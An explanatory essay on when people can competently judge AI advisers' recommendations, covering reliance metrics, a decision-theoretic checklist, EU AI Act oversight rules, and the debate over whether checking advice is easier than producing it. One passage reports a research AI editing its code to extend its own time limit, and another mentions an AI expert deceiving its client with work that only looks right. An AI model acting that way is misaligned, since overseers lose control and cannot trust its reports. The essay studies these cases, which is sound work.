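# When people can competently judge an AI system's recommendations

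## What it means to judge a recommendation

An AI adviser is a system that recommends an action or an answer and leaves a person free to accept or reject it. Examples include software that marks a suspect region on a head scan for a radiologist, and a chatbot that someone asks whether to keep taking a medicine. Much of the case for using AI advisers in serious matters rests on the hope that people will accept the good recommendations and reject the bad ones. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes such human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

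The hope assumes that people can tell good recommendations from bad. Before asking when they can, it helps to distinguish four things that people conflate in everyday speech and in a fair amount of research: following advice, trusting an adviser, judging a recommendation and overseeing a system.

### Following, trusting, judging, overseeing

Researchers call acting on a recommendation reliance. It is a behaviour, so an observer can count how often it happens. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, distinguishes the two and points out that each can occur without the other. Somebody may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or may think highly of it mainly because it tends to agree with them.

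Judging a recommendation means forming a view on whether it is good. A person who does this may accept or reject the recommendation, but neither outcome proves that they judged it, since someone who accepts or rejects every recommendation automatically has judged none of them.

It is easy to read too much into counts of people who follow AI advice, as a survey by the Korea Consumer Agency illustrates. The agency questioned 500 adults who had used AI to buy or take medicines or supplements within the past year. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Half of Koreans who changed medication on AI advice suffered side effects* reports that 110 of them had stopped or changed a medicine because of AI information without consulting a professional, and that 56 of those 110 reported side effects. These figures show that many people follow AI advice, but not how many of the 110 weighed it first. They also don't show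 how much of the advice was wrong, since side effects also occur when a doctor changes a prescription, and the figures include no comparison group of such patients.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which assigned people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. The paper separates a task layer, where the work gets done, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work. In its example of software that checks head scans for bleeding, the emergency doctor who reads the software's flags belongs to the task layer. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the decisions and a safety officer who watches for a slow decline in the software's performance. The safety officer may work from weeks of pooled data and never look at an individual recommendation.

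Oversight requires the power to act as well as the ability to judge. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors review the treatment plans of a tool named DocBot. A doctor with no authority to change the plans could judge every one correctly and still protect nobody. A patient at home, by contrast, has full authority over what she takes but perhaps little ability to judge it. Much of oversight still depends on judgment, because an overseer who has to correct individual outputs must first recognise which ones are wrong.

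### Judging the advice and judging the adviser

Suppose a woman with high blood pressure has had a dry cough for a month. She describes it to a chatbot, which recommends that she stop her current tablet and switch to a different kind.

She can judge this recommendation directly, by its content, its reasons and its expected results. The leaflet in the box may list a dry cough as a side effect, which would support the recommendation. She also needs to consider whether the cough began after she started the tablet or with a cold, what will happen to her blood pressure while she switches tablets, and whether she would rather put up with the cough than try a drug that might suit her less. Her answers depend on what she knows, what she can foresee and what matters to her, not on where the recommendation came from. She would face the same questions if a neighbour had made the same suggestion for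 the same reasons.

Judging a recommendation indirectly means looking for evidence about the adviser rather than the tablet. A patient might ask how often the chatbot has been right about medicines, who tested it and on what kinds of cases, and whether it asks about other illnesses before it answers. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Korean agency examined four chatbots and found that ChatGPT and Perplexity gave information about medicines from symptoms alone, without checking the user's age, existing conditions or other drugs. A patient who knew this would have reason to be cautious even if she knew nothing about pharmacology.

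In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that a patient, a manager or a regulator can reasonably rely on signs that the whole process is reliable when deciding whether to accept a result that a person and an AI system produced together. These signs include past results on the same task and how well the process fits the standards of the field. People who accept a result on these grounds do not have to retrace how it was produced.

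Deference is accepting a recommendation because of its source, without judging its content. A person who defers may have excellent indirect grounds or none at all, and an observer can't easily tell which. People also combine direct and indirect judgment. If the woman phones a pharmacist and takes the pharmacist's word for it, the pharmacist has judged the recommendation directly, and she has judged the pharmacist.

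### Telling right from wrong, and saying yes more often

Suppose someone later works out the correct answer, called the ground truth, for each case on which an adviser made a recommendation. Each decision then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the recommendation was right and whether the person accepted it.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings, each with an AI system's verdict, and the researchers chose the listings so that the verdict was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw only the verdict. Another saw the fullest display, which added separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, with a written explanation for each verdict. The table gives the share of all decisions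 in each cell, first for the verdict alone and then for the fullest display.

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Correct acceptance: 50.8%, then 58.0% | Overreliance: 14.1%, then 16.1% |
| **Rejected** | Underreliance: 24.2%, then 17.0% | Correct rejection: 10.9%, then 8.9% |

Overreliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. A decision is correct when a person accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. People decided correctly 61.8% of the time with the bare display and 66.9% with the fullest, so at first glance the fuller display made them better judges.

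Readiness to accept is how often a person accepts recommendations, whatever their quality. Discrimination is how well a person separates right recommendations from wrong ones. A simple measure of it is the rate at which they accept right recommendations minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Participants accepted about 65% of recommendations with the bare display and about 74% with the fullest one, but their discrimination hardly improved. With the bare display, they accepted 67.8% of the right recommendations and 56.2% of the wrong ones, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. With the fullest display, they accepted 77.4% of the right ones and 64.6% of the wrong ones, a gap of 12.8 points.

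Accuracy went up all the same, and a line of algebra explains why. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $H$ the rate at which a person accepts right ones, and $F$ the rate at which the person accepts wrong ones. Then

$$\text{share of correct decisions} = pH + (1-p)(1-F).$$

If $H$ and $F$ both rise by the same amount $d$, discrimination does not change, but the share of correct decisions changes by $(2p-1)d$. In the car experiment $p$ was 0.75, so a flat rise of nine points in acceptance would by itself raise accuracy by about four and a half points, most of the five that the researchers observed. The same rise would leave accuracy unchanged if the adviser were right half the time, and would reduce it if the adviser were right less often. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless we know how often the adviser was right.

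Mishra and colleagues interpret their results the same way, though their evidence on wrong advice is limited. The advice was wrong in only a quarter of the trials, and in those trials the differences among the experiment's four displays were too small to rule out chance.

Such a table also can't separate people who followed the AI's verdict from those who would have reached the same answer alone, because the participants saw the verdict from the start. In many experiments, participants therefore give their own answer first, and researchers then look at the cases where the advice differs from it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accordingly defines the level of reliance as $\Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$, the probability that a person's final choice $a$ matches the AI recommendation $y^{AI}$, given that it differs from the human one, $y^{H}$. This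 measures readiness to accept advice, with chance agreement removed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also takes correctness into account by distinguishing four outcomes: a person who started out right may reject wrong advice or give in to it, and a person who started out wrong may accept right advice or resist it. Overreliance in this scheme is narrower than in the table above, since it covers only people who had the right answer and gave it up.

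Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who feels 90% sure of each of a hundred judgements but gets only sixty right is badly calibrated. A person can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between right and wrong verdicts. A participant in the car experiment who gave every listing's verdict a 75% chance of being right would have been perfectly calibrated about the adviser but unable to tell which verdicts to reject.

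### When there is no answer key

All these measures require ground truth, which the person making the decision does not have. Ferrario and colleagues observe that measures of joint human and AI performance summarize past cases and do not show whom to rely on in the case at hand. They add that if the correct answer were available at the time of the decision, the AI prediction would be redundant.

Sometimes the right answer becomes clear later. A scan or a biopsy may settle a diagnosis within days. A woman who changes her blood pressure tablets because of a cough will have to wait some weeks, and even then she may not know whether the old tablet caused it. If the cough fades, it may have been a cold that was already ending, and she can't see what would have happened if she had kept taking the old tablet. Part of her question also has no answer that someone else could write down in advance,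 because whether a lasting mild cough is worth accepting for a drug that controls her blood pressure depends on how much the cough bothers her.

To score people's judgements, experimenters choose tasks that have an answer key, or they make one. In the car study, three automotive experts decided which prices were reasonable without seeing the AI verdicts or the sales website's own price rating. This is sensible, but "right" then means "in agreement with three experts", and a buyer who disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong about what the car was worth to him. The participants in these experiments are also mostly amateurs; Raees and Papangelis found lay participants or crowd workers in 20 of their 22 studies. The best measurements of human judgement therefore come from tasks that somebody could score, done largely by people with no training in them. Applying the results to a consultant's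 office or a cabinet meeting requires further argument.

### Advisers that outperform the people they advise

The question matters more now that, in some fields, we can't safely assume the person receiving advice would usually do the task better alone. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of a Microsoft system that works through a medical case step by step, deciding what to ask the patient and which tests to order. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system was more than twice as accurate on complex cases as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet, and it also did better than physicians on scenarios from a large database of emergency admissions.

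An earlier Microsoft preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes such a test, built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of a case and must request each further finding from a second AI model. The correct diagnoses are already known, and no real patient is involved. The study also compared the system only with generalists, so it does not show that the system outperforms specialists in their own fields. Generalists are still the relevant group for studying how well doctors judge recommendations, since a general physician would often be the one to receive such a diagnosis and decide what to do with it. To illustrate the difficulty, In-Mind asks how often doctors would recognise a tool's errors if the tool diagnosed 90% of cases correctly and the doctors 80%.

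There are three competing views of what competent judging requires. On the first, the layered checklist, a person must know the situation and the options, be able to predict what each option would lead to, and be able to say which result is better. Each ability depends on the one before. On the second view, checking a recommendation is easier than producing it, so a person can judge well with less ability than it took to arrive at the advice. On the third, people should judge the adviser instead of the advice, using its track record and other evidence of its reliability.

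## The view that a person needs three abilities, in order

The three abilities on the layered checklist are knowledge of the facts and options, predictive ability, and evaluative ability, which means ranking the predicted outcomes by the standards that matter in the case. They come in this order because someone who has the facts wrong will predict the wrong results and then evaluate outcomes that were never likely.

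The checklist combines parts of accounts published by AI oversight researchers, human-factors engineers, psychiatrists and economists. None of the accounts compared below presents the three abilities as an ordered test. The best argument for combining the abilities comes from decision theory, the formal study of how to choose when results are uncertain.

### The argument from expected value

Decision theorists usually compare uncertain options by their expected value, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable each one is. Write $s$ for a state, meaning one way the facts might be, and $o$ for an outcome. The expected value of an action $a$ is then

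$$V(a)=\sum_s p(s)\sum_o p(o\mid a,s)\,u(o).$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that the facts are as $s$ describes them, $p(o\mid a,s)$ is the probability that outcome $o$ follows if the person does $a$ in that state, and $u(o)$ is how good $o$ is. By this standard, a recommendation to do $a$ is good if no other available option has a higher expected value.

Knowledge gives a person $p(s)$ and the list of options to compare, predictive ability gives them $p(o\mid a,s)$, and evaluative ability gives them $u(o)$. Because the formula multiplies these three terms, a person who has no idea about one of them can't work out $V(a)$, however good they are at the other two. This supports calling each ability necessary, and the absence of any other term in the formula supports calling them jointly sufficient.

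The claim is that anyone who judges well must somehow arrive at the ranking of options that the sum would give, even if they never calculate it, and that they can't do this reliably without something that serves the purpose of each term. The argument doesn't depend heavily on expected value. A very cautious person might ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She would still have to know her options, foresee what each could lead to, and compare the worst outcomes.

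The formula also suggests an order for the abilities. A forecast starts from some state of affairs, and a person can only weigh up outcomes that they have thought of, so mistakes at one step carry into the next. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, gives an example from organisations. (Jev is a commercial AI model that returns quick, structured verdicts for other software to use.) If an evaluator receives a summary that has lost an important qualification, applying the criteria perfectly will not restore it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, similarly distinguish two reasons why human reviewers miss mistakes. A further review helps if the reviewers are merely fallible, but not if they lack the understanding to find that type of failure.

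### An invented example: surgery or monitoring

In an invented case, a patient has a tumour that is aggressive with probability 0.2. If it is aggressive, her chance of surviving ten years is 0.90 with surgery and 0.70 with monitoring. If it is not, her chance is 0.97 either way. Surgery leaves lasting side effects in 30% of patients. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and $c$ is the harm of the side effects on the same scale. An AI adviser recommends surgery.

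$$V(\text{surgery}) = 0.2(0.90)+0.8(0.97)-0.3c = 0.956-0.3c$$

$$V(\text{monitoring}) = 0.2(0.70)+0.8(0.97) = 0.916$$

Surgery adds 0.04 to her chance of survival but has a downside of $0.3c$, so it is the better choice only if $c$ is below about 0.13. If the tumour had a 0.5 probability of being aggressive, surgery would add 0.10, and the limit on $c$ would rise to about 0.33.

Suppose $c$ is 0.2 for this patient, meaning she would accept a 20-point drop in her chance of survival to avoid side effects that were otherwise certain. Monitoring is then better for her, so she should reject the recommendation. The table shows what happens if she makes one mistake and gets everything else right.

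| Her mistake | Survival gained by surgery | Cost of side effects | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.060 | Monitoring |
| Knowledge: she puts the chance of an aggressive tumour at 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.060 | Surgery |
| Prediction: she expects side effects in 10% of patients instead of 30% | 0.040 | 0.020 | Surgery |
| Evaluation: in a fright, she puts $c$ at 0.05, though on reflection she would put it at 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.015 | Surgery |

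Any one of these errors leads her to accept a wrong recommendation, but two errors can cancel out. If she puts the chance of an aggressive tumour at 0.5 and $c$ at 0.4, she calculates a gain of 0.10 and a loss of 0.12 from surgery, so she rejects it. She is right only by luck, so a correct verdict in one case is poor evidence that someone has the three abilities.

She can also go wrong by not knowing all her options. Suppose a harmless test could show for certain whether the tumour is aggressive. Testing first, and operating only if it is, would give the same overall survival as immediate surgery (0.956), but only 6% of patients would have side effects. The expected value would be 0.944, against 0.916 for monitoring and 0.896 for immediate surgery. A patient who has never heard of the test could compare surgery with monitoring correctly and still not choose the best option.

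### How existing lists compare

The nearest published match for the checklist comes from research on human oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
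- epistemic access, which means sufficient knowledge of the decision they face;
- self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, which in oversight means wanting to reduce the risks.

All three layers fit inside epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues include in it understanding what the system is doing and what the risks and benefits are, what effects each possible intervention would have, and which of those effects are most desirable. They illustrate the overseer's position with a small decision tree, whose branches are the possible actions and whose end points are the consequences.

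The other three conditions have no counterpart in the checklist. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and deliberately overrides its high rankings for people of colour, though he might know which applicants deserve a place. They also describe the supervisor of a fleet of self-driving vehicles whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The conditions and the checklist differ partly because the conditions are meant to reduce risk, which requires the power to act, while the checklist is only for telling good recommendations from bad. But attention and motive also affect how well a person judges, so leaving them out of the checklist is harder to justify.

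Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act is less demanding about what overseers must know. The text that the European Parliament approved in 2024 requires providers to enable overseers to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor how it works, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. These abilities require knowledge of the software, but none requires overseers to predict what will happen if someone follows the advice or judge whether that result is better than the alternative. A doctor could understand a tumour-grading program perfectly, interpret its scores correctly and know how to override it, but have no idea what monitoring the tumour would mean for the patient. Article 26(2)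 partly fills the gap by requiring overseers to have the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't specify what they must be competent to do. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input, which an overseer may need to understand just as well.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the same date, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It adds that these dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

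*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only recommending them. It lists four components of effective oversight: adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. This list also has an order, because intervention depends on the other three. A pause button, for example, is no use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

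Passi and Singh add observation to the three layers. They describe an experiment by the company Sakana AI with a system built to automate scientific research. When experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. A user who saw only the finished result would have had no reason to suspect this. Similarly, the patient with the tumour may have a sound view of her own case but not know that the adviser took its survival figures from much younger patients.

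Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how pilots and other operators keep track of a changing situation, divided what she called situation awareness into three levels. An operator perceives the relevant elements of the situation, comprehends what they mean, and projects how the situation will develop in the near future. The first two levels correspond to knowledge and the third to predictive ability. Separating perception from comprehension is useful because a patient may have read her biopsy report without understanding what the grade on it means. The levels don't include evaluative ability because Endsley's model treats the decision as a later step. Patients often have to judge which of two outcomes is worse, which pilots seldom need to do.

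Clinical tests of decision-making capacity take values into account. Doctors use them to decide whether a patient may consent to or refuse a treatment. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso identified four relevant abilities: to communicate a choice, to understand the relevant information, to appreciate how it applies to one's own situation, and to reason about the options. A patient lacks appreciation if, for example, she can repeat that untreated aggressive tumours often kill people but refuses to believe that hers could kill her.

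These tests are easier to pass than the checklist in one important way, because the patient doesn't have to notice if the doctor's diagnosis or forecasts are wrong. She has to understand them, apply them to herself and reason with them. Someone can therefore have full legal capacity to accept the surgery without being able to judge whether the recommendation is good.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb distinguished the second layer from the third in a 2019 paper. They argued that machine learning mainly makes prediction cheaper, while a decision also needs a set of possible actions and a judgement about payoffs. Hill divides the work further, into four functions: prediction (what is likely to be true or to happen), evaluation (how something performs against a criterion), organisational judgement (which grounds matter and what follows from them) and authorisation (whether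 those grounds justify a commitment). His "evaluation" is narrower than the checklist's "evaluative ability". A program can establish that a proposal meets every criterion on a form without establishing that the form contains the right criteria. Evaluative ability covers both tasks, and the second is often harder.

| Account | Overlap with the three layers | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | All three, within epistemic access | Power to act, self-control, fitting intentions |
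| Article 14(4) | Knowledge, but of the AI system | Awareness of overreliance, power to override and stop |
| Passi and Singh | Knowledge, again of the AI system | Observation of what the system does, control, timely intervention |
| Endsley | Knowledge and prediction | The difference between perceiving a fact and understanding it |
| Appelbaum and Grisso | All three, using forecasts that a doctor supplies | Applying the facts to oneself, communicating a choice |
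| Hill | Prediction and evaluation | Choosing the criteria, deciding whether the grounds justify a commitment |

### Spotting bad advice without all three abilities

Some recommendations are so bad that people can reject them without predicting the consequences. If the adviser recommends surgery because the tumour is harmless and best left alone, a patient with no medical knowledge can see that this doesn't make sense. A surgeon can likewise refuse a recommendation to forge the patient's signature on the consent form without working out what would happen.

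The literature on oversight allows for this. Under Gaube and colleagues' definition, overseers may intervene when established criteria or legal provisions call for it, not only when their professional judgement does. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that an organisation can train people to detect AI failures even if they are not experts in the task. Manheim and Homewood discuss code that language models write for large software systems. Even the programmers who maintain such a system often do not understand what a change will do, so watching changes as they happen achieves little, but automated tests can still catch some of the faulty ones.

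A defender of the checklist can answer that a contradiction discredits the adviser's reasons but does not show whether the recommendation is right. The patient who notices that the stated reason makes no sense has good grounds for not acting on it, but she does not yet know whether surgery is right for her, and different figures might support it. Tests and trained fault-finders are similarly limited to the kinds of error that someone thought to look for, so a recommendation that passes every test may still be wrong for this patient.

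The forged signature is harder for a defender of this view to explain. The defender could describe the outcome as "the patient has an operation she did not agree to". That outcome is certain, so the judgment would still involve all three abilities, but predicting the outcome would add nothing to it. It is more honest to concede that people sometimes reject an act for what it is, whatever its consequences, and that they can then rely almost entirely on evaluative ability.

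A person can sometimes do without most of the knowledge, too. If the patient didn't mind the side effects at all, $c$ would be zero. Surgery would then be better for her if the tumour were aggressive and no worse if it were not (decision theorists call this dominance), so she would not need to know how likely it was to be aggressive. She would still need the survival figures, which belong to the second layer, to establish dominance.

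So a person can reject a recommendation without the three abilities, but comes much closer to needing them to accept one on its merits. Finding no contradiction, broken rule or failed test shows only that nothing is obviously wrong. A recommendation of surgery for this patient would pass all three checks, even though surgery is slightly worse for them than monitoring.

### What the three abilities leave out

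A surgeon might have all three abilities to a high standard but read the adviser's recommendation at the end of a night shift, with thirty seconds to consider it and more pay if she operates. Relying on her verdict would be rash.

Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion and time pressure among the things that inhibit effective oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) likewise argues that overseers need motivation as well as understanding and control, because they must be willing and able to do the work diligently and attentively, which depends on how well their job is designed.

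Defenders of the checklist usually distinguish competence from performance. A tired surgeon may perform worse, but she hasn't lost her knowledge of tumours. On this reading, the checklist describes who could judge the recommendation in decent conditions, and the hospital is responsible for providing those conditions. The defence is fair but incomplete. A hospital can't learn from the checklist alone how well the surgeon judges recommendations at the end of her shift, and it needs to know this to find out whether its safeguards work.

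Separating competence from performance helps less with self-knowledge. A person has to know how far to trust her belief about the tumour, as well as what that belief is. Suppose the surgeon gives a tumour a 0.2 probability of being aggressive, but half of the tumours she rates this way turn out to be aggressive. Even in decent conditions and with good motives, she would reject surgery for patients who need it. The defender could correctly say that she lacked knowledge because her $p(s)$ was wrong, but nothing on the checklist would have prompted her to look at her own record.

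The most serious omission is knowledge of the adviser. The patient's estimate of 0.2 left out one piece of evidence, which is that the adviser recommended surgery. Suppose that it recommends surgery for 90% of aggressive tumours and only 20% of the others, and that her estimate did not already draw on the same tests. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that her tumour is aggressive is now

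$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.2}\approx 0.53.$$

Surgery is then better as long as $c$ is below about 0.35. Her $c$ is 0.2, so she should accept surgery, although she would have been right to refuse it on her own evidence alone. But if the adviser recommends surgery for 90% of aggressive tumours and 80% of the others, the probability rises only to 0.22 and she should still refuse. The recommendation is the same in both cases, but the adviser behaves differently with other patients, and she can't learn how by thinking harder about her own tumour.

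A person without any such knowledge may be better off not judging individual recommendations at all. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), a probability analysis of fallible computer advice, concludes that people who lack the ability to use such advice well should either routinely accept it or routinely ignore it, because weighing each piece does them more harm than good. Arithmetic gives a similar result for anyone who cannot tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. If she accepts half of the recommendations at random and uses her own answer for the rest, she will be right 85% of the time, which is worse than always accepting.

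Defenders can reply that the adviser's reliability is one more fact about the situation and so belongs under the first ability, which keeps the list at three. But the checklist is then no longer purely a guide to judging recommendations directly, because the person also needs evidence about their source. How good such evidence is, and whether it could replace the other abilities, are questions for the view that people should judge the adviser instead.

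### How strict the order is

The formula supports the order less firmly than it seems to, because its value term $u(o)$ does not depend on either probability. A patient can know that she would hate the side effects before she knows how likely they are, or even whether she has a tumour. Doctors and patients rely on this when the doctor supplies the probabilities and the patient supplies the values. This arrangement could not work if evaluative ability required predictive ability in the same person.

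*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives the defender some support. Its central thesis, contrary to the standard view in decision theory, is that beliefs about what causes what often can and should guide judgements about how one thing's value depends on another's. The paper sets out a formal condition that links a person's utilities to a causal graph, a diagram of causes and effects. Someone who changes their mind about the causes can use this condition to work out which value judgements they need to revise and which they can keep.

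Suppose the tumour patient puts $c$ at 0.2 mainly because she thinks the side effects would force her to give up her job. If she then learns that nearly everybody who has them goes back to work, her estimate of $c$ ought to fall, although she values her job as much as before. The 0.2 depended partly on a forecast, even though it looked like a pure value judgement. Values that don't depend on such a forecast, such as how much her work matters to her for its own sake, can stay the same whatever she learns about the treatment.

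The 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes a related problem with teaching an AI system human values by asking people many questions about what they want. People have limited knowledge and reasoning ability, as well as cognitive and ethical biases, so their answers are not always reliable. This gives some support to the checklist's ordering, since people who misunderstand a situation will often misreport what they would want in it.

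The earlier abilities also depend on the later ones, because which facts are worth finding out depends on a person's values. A patient who sings for a living would ask whether the operation could damage her voice, while another patient might never think of it. Operators also often use their forecasts to decide where to look next, which is why Endsley later objected to readers who took her three levels for a fixed sequence. Hill similarly says that his four functions differ in purpose and are not separate mental processes, and he points out that prediction can be part of evaluation.

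The best defence of the order is that it describes what a finished judgement depends on, whatever sequence people think in. A mathematician may guess a theorem before proving the lemmas, but the theorem still depends on them. This seems right for the step from knowledge to prediction, because a forecast about the tumour can be no sounder than the facts it starts from. It is only partly right for the step from prediction to evaluation. The final ranking of surgery and monitoring depends on the forecasts, but some of the values behind that ranking don't.

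### How much ability is enough

Sterz and colleagues treat an overseer's effectiveness as a matter of degree, and call an overseer effective if they are effective enough for the context in which they work. The overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about some aspects of the decision, as long as they know enough to achieve the purpose of their oversight.

The tumour example makes "enough" more precise. With the original survival figures, surgery is the better choice when the probability of an aggressive tumour is above $1.5c$. A patient whose $c$ is 0.6 should therefore refuse surgery unless that probability exceeds 0.9, so she could judge the recommendation correctly with almost any belief about the probability. For a patient whose $c$ is 0.14, the threshold is 0.21, so she would have to distinguish a probability of 0.20 from one of 0.22.

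Hardly anyone could do that, but it matters little in her case, because surgery is only 0.002 worse for her than monitoring when the true probability is 0.20. When two options are nearly equal in value, telling them apart takes great precision, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. The dangerous cases are those where a plausible mistake puts someone well past the tipping point, as it does for the patient with $c$ at 0.2 who believes the tumour has a 50% chance of being aggressive.

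The harm a mistake does also depends on the decision. Equally poor judgement may lead to a wrong verdict on a cough mixture or on an operation, but it makes sense to demand more of the person who decides about the operation. In medical ethics, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a sliding scale for patients, in which the more a choice endangers the patient, the better her reasoning must be before doctors treat the choice as competent. Critics objected that the same patient could then count as competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it.

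The objection is more serious for AI advice. If a hospital assumes that its adviser is usually right, rejecting a recommendation looks riskier than accepting it, so a sliding scale would demand more ability from staff who say no than from staff who say yes. Staff who fell short of the higher standard would be free to agree with the adviser but not to disagree with it. A defender can avoid this by setting a single standard for each decision, based on how much harm a mistake in either direction could do. A doctor who falls below that standard may then neither approve nor refuse the surgery, and should pass the case to someone else.

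The standard also depends on the person's role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways a person can make an AI system safer, each more demanding than the last. The person can take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, detect inadequate output and decide whether to override it, or rely on the system selectively enough that the two together do better than either would alone. A junior doctor might be competent to take over when the tumour software crashes but not to notice when it misreads a scan.

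In practice a hospital still has to set a threshold, because it must decide whether to give someone the job of judging recommendations. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given context. A very high threshold would defeat the checklist's purpose, because a doctor whose facts, forecasts and sense of the patient's values were all as good as the adviser's could judge nearly any of its recommendations but would have little need of them.

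## The view that checking advice is easier than producing it

Some AI researchers think that a person can judge an adviser's recommendations even if she is much less able than the adviser. In their view, she can recognise a good answer that she could never have found herself.

### Multiplying and factoring

Suppose someone wants to know which two prime numbers multiply to give 8,633. If she tries the primes in order by hand, 23 of them fail before one divides the number exactly. If an adviser tells her that the answer is 89 and 97, she can check the product with one multiplication. She doesn't need to know how the adviser found the two numbers, or whether it is usually reliable. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but it would need far longer than a lifetime to factor the product with the methods in general use.

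In computer science, NP is the class of problems for which a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, lets a computer quickly confirm a correct answer. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved it, that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

### Leike's case for supervising AI on hard tasks

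Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment research), extended the idea well beyond mathematics in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He worried that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Training that depends on people rating a system's output should then begin to fail.

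Leike's hope rested on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators who could never play professional sport can see who is winning, and people who could not build a smartphone can tell which one they prefer. He accepted exceptions, especially in cryptography. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. But he claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

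Leike's most careful example concerns software. People are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, so they can't reliably evaluate one that an AI system has written. But if somebody tells a programmer which line is faulty and which input makes it fail, she can confirm the bug much more easily than she could have found it. Leike wanted other AI systems to point out the bugs. The example supports a narrower claim than his slogan, because it is about confirming a flaw that someone has already found.

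The sporting examples also have a visible result, which most advice lacks when someone has to decide whether to follow it. Leike noted that anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game without understanding the winner's strategy. But a player who receives a recommended move halfway through the game has no result to look at, and neither does a patient deciding about an operation. Leike also doubted whether anyone has a good system for working out which economic policies are good.

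### Wentworth's ignorant client

John Wentworth (2023) criticized plans of this kind in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that no one can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

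Wentworth thinks this is what usually happens when people hand over intellectual work they could not do themselves. A client without expertise can't specify the problem, and she can't tell experts from impostors because that also takes some expertise. She may not notice if the work fails, so she can't improve matters by trial and error. An expert may even profit from giving her something that only looks right. His remedy is for the client to learn the subject. He expects partial knowledge to help, because a manager who has thought about how AI systems fail will catch more mistakes than one who hasn't, even if she still misses many.

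In the comments, Jonathan Paulson replied that the argument "proves way too much". People constantly buy work they could not do themselves, and he thought this succeeds because it is often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, could not have done all the thinking that goes into an iPhone, and the head of Boeing could not fully design a modern aeroplane.

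In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy similarly argues that if validating an idea were not easier than inventing it, someone with a correct solution to the alignment problem would find it no easier to convince people than someone with a wrong one. She doesn't think we live in that world. But she accepts that an AI expert might deceive its client, and would proceed only in small steps with strong safeguards.

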